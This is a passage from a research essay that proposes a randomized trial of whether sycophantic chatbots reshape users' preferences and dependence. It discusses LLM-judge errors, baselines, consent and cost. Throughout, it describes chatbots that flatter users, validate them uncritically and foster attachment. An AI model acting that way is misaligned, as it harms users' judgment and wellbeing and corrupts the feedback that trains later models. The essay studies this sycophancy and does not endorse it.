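| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With a majority rule, the judge mistook most of the sycophantic conversations for parasocial ones. This mistake could create a false result in the exposure trial. Suppose researchers used the rule on 1,000 conversations from each group, none of them parasocial. If 40% of the compliant group's conversations and 10% of the other group's were sycophantic, the judge would report about 240 parasocial conversations in the compliant group and 60 in the other. Attachment would seem four times as common in the compliant group only because its chatbot was more sycophantic.

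Requiring all five votes removed the errors, but ten sycophantic conversations are too few to show that the rule is reliable. A rule that wrongly blocked a quarter of such conversations would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors in ten. Claude also wrote the conversations, which may have made the parasocial ones unusually easy for another Claude model to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that they used only synthetic conversations and one family of judge, and that the method needs about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot.

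One conversation met the strictest rule after the user's first message, which said the chatbot was the only source they trusted. The chatbot hadn't yet replied, so nothing it said in that conversation could have caused the attachment. Even a perfectly accurate detector therefore could not replace random assignment.

### The lack of an untouched baseline

A more basic objection is that nobody has "true" preferences to compare with. Friends, advertising, search engines and earlier chatbots have already shaped what people want from a machine, so it may seem arbitrary to treat unexposed users' preferences as the ones people "already" had.

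Random assignment answers part of this objection. If two groups were alike at the start and then used different chatbots, a clear difference in their later ratings is an effect of the chatbots, whatever shaped people's preferences before. This holds even if neither group's preferences are authentic.

Participants' earlier chatbot use can still distort the estimate. Suppose it had already doubled the share who favour deference, from 10% to 20%. In the illustration, a model trained on their feedback at the start of the trial would then be at 46% instead of 38%. If exposure during the trial brought the group to the same final level, the copy trained on its feedback afterwards would again reach 53%. Changed habits would seem to add 7 points instead of 15, and ordinary reinforcement 16 instead of 8. Half of those 16 points would really come from an earlier turn of the loop. Recruiting people who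 have hardly used chatbots would reduce this problem, but they may be unusual in other ways.

Researchers can also state openly which standard they chose, so that others can dispute it, without claiming that it is neutral. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) acknowledges that human preferences have no ground truth. It defines certain "safe shifts" and estimates how far a recommender moves people away from them. In simulations, recommenders penalized for unwanted shifts stayed much closer to the safe ones. For a chatbot, one possible standard is how people's tastes would develop with a version that always let them choose between a draft and a question.

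A shift in users' preferences isn't necessarily bad. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, their later one, or neither, and argue that the answer depends on why the preference changed. Some changes come from reflection and others from tiredness or lapses of attention. An exposed user may prefer finished messages because they have learned that the drafts are good and save them an hour. To test this, researchers could show unexposed users a selection of drafts and how the recipients reacted. If those users then rated compliant answers as highly as exposed users did, the exposed users' preference would more likely come from information than from habit. Their feedback would still strengthen the loop, but the resulting model might serve people better.

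### Consent, harm and cost

The trial would give some people a chatbot that might make them dependent. That is easier to justify if the chatbot is no more compliant than products people already use. Researchers could also recruit people who already use such a product heavily and give half of them a less compliant version. This would add no risk for anyone, but it would test whether existing habits fade, and habits may fade more slowly than they form.

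Stanford's ethics board has already approved a shorter trial, the three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which gave some participants a sycophantic chatbot. The researchers deliberately chose topics where uncritical validation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A six-month trial would need more protection, including regular checks on participants, rules for stopping early and help for anyone who struggled without the chatbot afterwards.

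Informed consent could weaken the effect the researchers want to measure. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. A consent form that explained exactly how a compliant chatbot might change someone could have a similar effect. The researchers could instead tell both groups about the possible risks without saying which version of the chatbot they had, and explain the full hypothesis at the end. The measured effect might still be smaller than in ordinary life, where most users get no such warning.

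Keeping enough participants may be harder than paying them. In the three-week study, 15.7% of people with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, despite a $10 bonus for doing so. If people kept leaving at that rate for six months, only about 23% would remain, although departures would probably slow. At the study's median pay of $12 an hour, two groups of 400 people, with each person doing four ten-minute sessions a week for six months, would cost up to about $166,000, before staff and computing. Retraining needn't add much to the cost, since Ali and colleagues used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained only a small number of added weights.

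A company could run the trial more cheaply by assigning its own customers to different versions, as it already does in A/B tests. But accepting a product's terms is weak consent to a six-month experiment on one's habits. Some customers might also ask to keep the compliant version when the trial ends, and that request wouldn't prove the version was good for them.
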